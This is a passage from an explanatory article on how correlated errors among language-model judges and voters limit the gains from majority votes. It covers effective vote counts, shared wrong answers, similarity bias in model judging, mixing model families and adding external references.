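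People also fall short of independence by this measure. Kohli simulated ten annotators by drawing ten of the human labels for each item at random. The ten were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The draws for any one item are independent, so the whole shortfall comes from differences between items. On an ambiguous item, many annotators disagree with the most common label at once. Converted to nine annotators, the figures are about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9. These are a fairer comparison for nine models than nine full votes, and the models still fall well below them.

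Ambiguity doesn't explain the rest of the judges' shared errors. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth 2.67 independent votes, only slightly more than on the full set. They were worth the least on RewardBench, which has no human poll for them to depart from.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested a larger panel of 32 models on the same three tasks and found a similar result, 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. It also measured how well the judges' votes reproduced the spread of human opinion. If people split 60-30-10 over three labels, a panel does well on this measure when its votes split in about the same way. The 32 judges came as close to the human split as 2.3 to 3.8 people picked at random would. A third measure, of how varied the judges' departures from human opinion were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. The count of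 about two is the relevant one for a group that has to return one answer, while the highest figures are relevant to someone studying disagreement.

### A similar panel that beat its best judge

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used a panel to check product data at Amazon. Each judge read a product description and decided whether a stated value, such as "colour: silver", was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. The researchers combined seven models from different families with three prompts to make 21 judges, which they ran on 12,726 products in four languages.

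The average correlation between two configurations' errors was 0.36. It was 0.53 when both used the same model and 0.34 when they used models from different families. By Kish's formula, the 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Yet the majority was right on 95.2% of products, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration.

The answer key may account for part of that lead. The descriptions were synthetic, so each came with an intended label. The panel's majority matched that label for 88.9% of products, and the researchers accepted those matches without human review, so the panel was automatically counted as right on them. An expert who audited 400 of these cases overturned 3%. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated that about 2% of all the final labels were wrong in this way. The panel's lead would disappear only if the best configuration had been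 right on roughly half or more of those cases, which is possible but would be surprising.

So two panels with nearly the same effective number of votes performed differently relative to their best members. The effective number measures how much errors overlap between pairs of voters, but the outcome of a majority vote depends on more than pairwise overlap.

### What the average correlation leaves out

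Suppose voters X, Y and Z are each wrong on half of all questions, and compare two ways in which their errors might fall.

| Questions | Wrong in group 1 | Wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | X, Y and Z | nobody |
| Second quarter | X | Y and Z |
| Third quarter | Y | X and Z |
| Fourth quarter | Z | X and Y |
| Majority is right | 75% | 25% |

In both groups, any two voters are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, the same rate as for independent voters. Every correlation is therefore zero, and the formula gives three effective votes for each group. But the majority in group 1 is right three times as often as the majority in group 2. Only group 1 has questions that every voter gets wrong.

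Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that designers should measure the share of such questions directly, because it limits the accuracy of any voting rule. Chen measured it for pools of up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered questions but did not judge one another. The effective votes in the table come from applying Kish's formula to Chen's correlations.

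| Test | Models | Average correlation | Effective votes | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 67 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 15 | 0.38 | 2.4 | 6 of 200 (3.0%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 0.27 | 3.2 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 52 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0 of 130 |

On two of the tests, these newer models were worth about as few votes as Kohli's judges, and on the other two they were worth somewhat more. The last two rows have almost the same correlation, but the models never failed together on the science questions and failed together on 8% of the programming problems. On MATH-500, a standard statistical model that used all the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the observed rate. The counts are small, so the exact rates are uncertain.

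The multiple-choice format probably explains the zero, since some of the 52 models would pick the right letter even by guessing. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions, there were ten that no model answered correctly. Multiple-choice tests can therefore overstate a group's ability to rescue a right answer on open questions.

### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

With more than two options, shared errors do the most damage when voters also choose the same wrong answer. Suppose two of five agents are right. The right answer wins 2-1-1-1 if the other three each give a different wrong answer, but loses 3-2 if they all give the same one. Kish's formula gives the same result in both cases because it uses only which agents were wrong.

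In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard with four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong answers were chosen at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

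Random choice is a weak baseline because exam writers include wrong options meant to tempt people. Two students who had never met would also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time when both were wrong. But some pairs of models agreed far more often than that. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. If a designer put both in a group, they would in effect cast a single vote on hard questions, despite coming from different companies.

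More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers and, where they had the data, shared architectures and similar sizes. The best models may be converging, or the few questions they still miss may be more likely to be misleading or have a mistake in the answer key. Either way, replacing weak voters with strong ones removes many errors, but a higher proportion of the remaining errors are shared.

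### Why similar models support one another

Shared errors also affect how models judge each other's answers. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key for other models. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong. The overrating was often largest for models from the judge's own company.

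In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges read 39 models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions and mark each one right or wrong without an answer key. The judges never read the other models' reasoning. The researchers measured similarity separately, using the models' choices on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Their measure counts agreement beyond what two independent models of the same accuracy would show.

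Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice versions. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

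Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias. As with self-votes, though, the cause may be a shared mistaken belief rather than favouritism. The study also can't establish that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody has a way to make a model less similar to a judge without changing the model's abilities.

A ban on self-votes doesn't stop similar agents from favoring each other's answers. Suppose agents A and B run on similar models and both answer 9, while C gives the correct answer, 8, and D answers 7. A and B vote for each other because each finds its own reasoning confirmed. C and D, whose answers match no other agent's, also vote for each other. When the designer merges matching answers, 9 wins with two votes, while 8 and 7 get one each.

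Barring agents from voting for models made by their own developer would stop A and B from voting for each other only if the same company made both. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44.

### Mixing model families

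Designers often choose models from different companies, hoping they will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 open models from five families. They trained simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activations whether it treated a claim as true, then counted how often two models accepted the same false claim.

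With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for cross-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, the share was higher for cross-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Some cross-family pairs included weaker models, and when those were left out, the share with the second type of classifier was 8.4% for both groups.

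If two judges each accept a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, the share that both accept is p² + rp(1 − p). When p is 20%, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces that share from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering p to 17% while leaving r at 0.36 reduces it slightly more, to 8.0%. If using a more varied pair of judges lowers r to 0.26 but raises p to 23%, the benefit of the lower correlation disappears.

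Chen found the same trade-off in votes. Across all 455 trios from 15 models, a majority vote scored on average ten points below the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro, since two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Mixing models helped when they were closer in quality. Among six models that scored between 74% and 86.5%, votes from three different models beat three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. The advantage on MATH-500 was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

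With three votes in *SynthAVE*, three families with one prompt each also did better than one family with three prompts, averaging 91.8% compared with 89.9%. Varying the prompts was still worthwhile, since nine configurations from three families averaged 93.7%, slightly more than the 93.2% for seven families with a single prompt.

### Fewer voters, chosen for their errors

Each additional correlated voter contributes less, so a smaller group can keep most of the benefit. Panels of five of Kohli's judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes on average, 90% of the figure for all nine. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge on its own raised the full panel's accuracy. A panel of the most accurate judge from each of the seven model families was equivalent to 1.93 votes, fewer than the 2.09 for an average panel of seven, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

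Li and colleagues looked for better small panels by comparing judges' errors directly. They started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two. In all eight tests, some replacement raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the judges' departures from human opinion 25 to 56% more varied by their measure. These replacements swapped judges ranked in the top six for accuracy for judges ranked 15th or lower. They picked each panel from thousands of candidates and scored it on the same items they had used to pick it, so part of the gain in accuracy is probably luck. The result, like the forecasting test in which three selected models slightly outscored a crowd of 25, is stronger evidence that a designer can drop redundant voters than that selection makes a group much more accurate.

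Choosing voters this way requires questions with known answers. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized after about 200 items, a manageable number for many uses. The same items can also be used to measure how often the whole group is wrong, although measuring a rate of a few percent requires a larger sample.

A designer can detect some shared errors without an answer key by asking judges about opposite claims. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two judges accept both, they share an error. On three sets of claims, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, 8 to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The check could prove an error rate of only 2 to 11%, because it misses cases where judges accept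 the false claim and reject the true one.

### Evidence from outside the group

Another remedy is to give voters information that can correct the belief they share. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small models judge factual claims, some of which contained a changed number or name. Without references, all three judges accepted the same false claim 3.1 times as often as independent judges would have when a number was changed, and 18 times as often when a name was changed. With a trusted reference for each claim, the same judges never unanimously accepted a false one.

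The factors of 3.1 and 18 depend partly on how often each judge errs, so the larger factor for names doesn't mean that changed names fooled the panel more often. If each judge accepts 40% of false claims, all three would accept 6.4% if their errors were independent and 40% if their errors were identical, about a sixfold increase. If each accepts 10%, the same change would raise the rate from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold increase. The correlations were similar, at 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names.

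Trusted references are the best case, since the researchers knew that each one settled the claim. When a keyword search supplied the references, the panel still accepted fewer false claims, but it also rejected more true ones. A search tool helped in the group discussions described earlier, but searching can create a new shared error if every voter reads the same mistaken page. When the answers are programs, running them on test inputs provides evidence that doesn't come from any of the models.

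Many systems save money by checking only the questions on which voters disagree, so they never check unanimous mistakes. Zhou and Lin use a labelled sample to measure how strongly a panel's errors are correlated. If the correlation is high, the system checks every claim that the majority accepts, including the unanimous ones. In a control test where the correlation was too low to trigger these checks, skipping them avoided reference lookups for about 28% of claims and raised the share of false claims accepted by only 0.4 percentage points.
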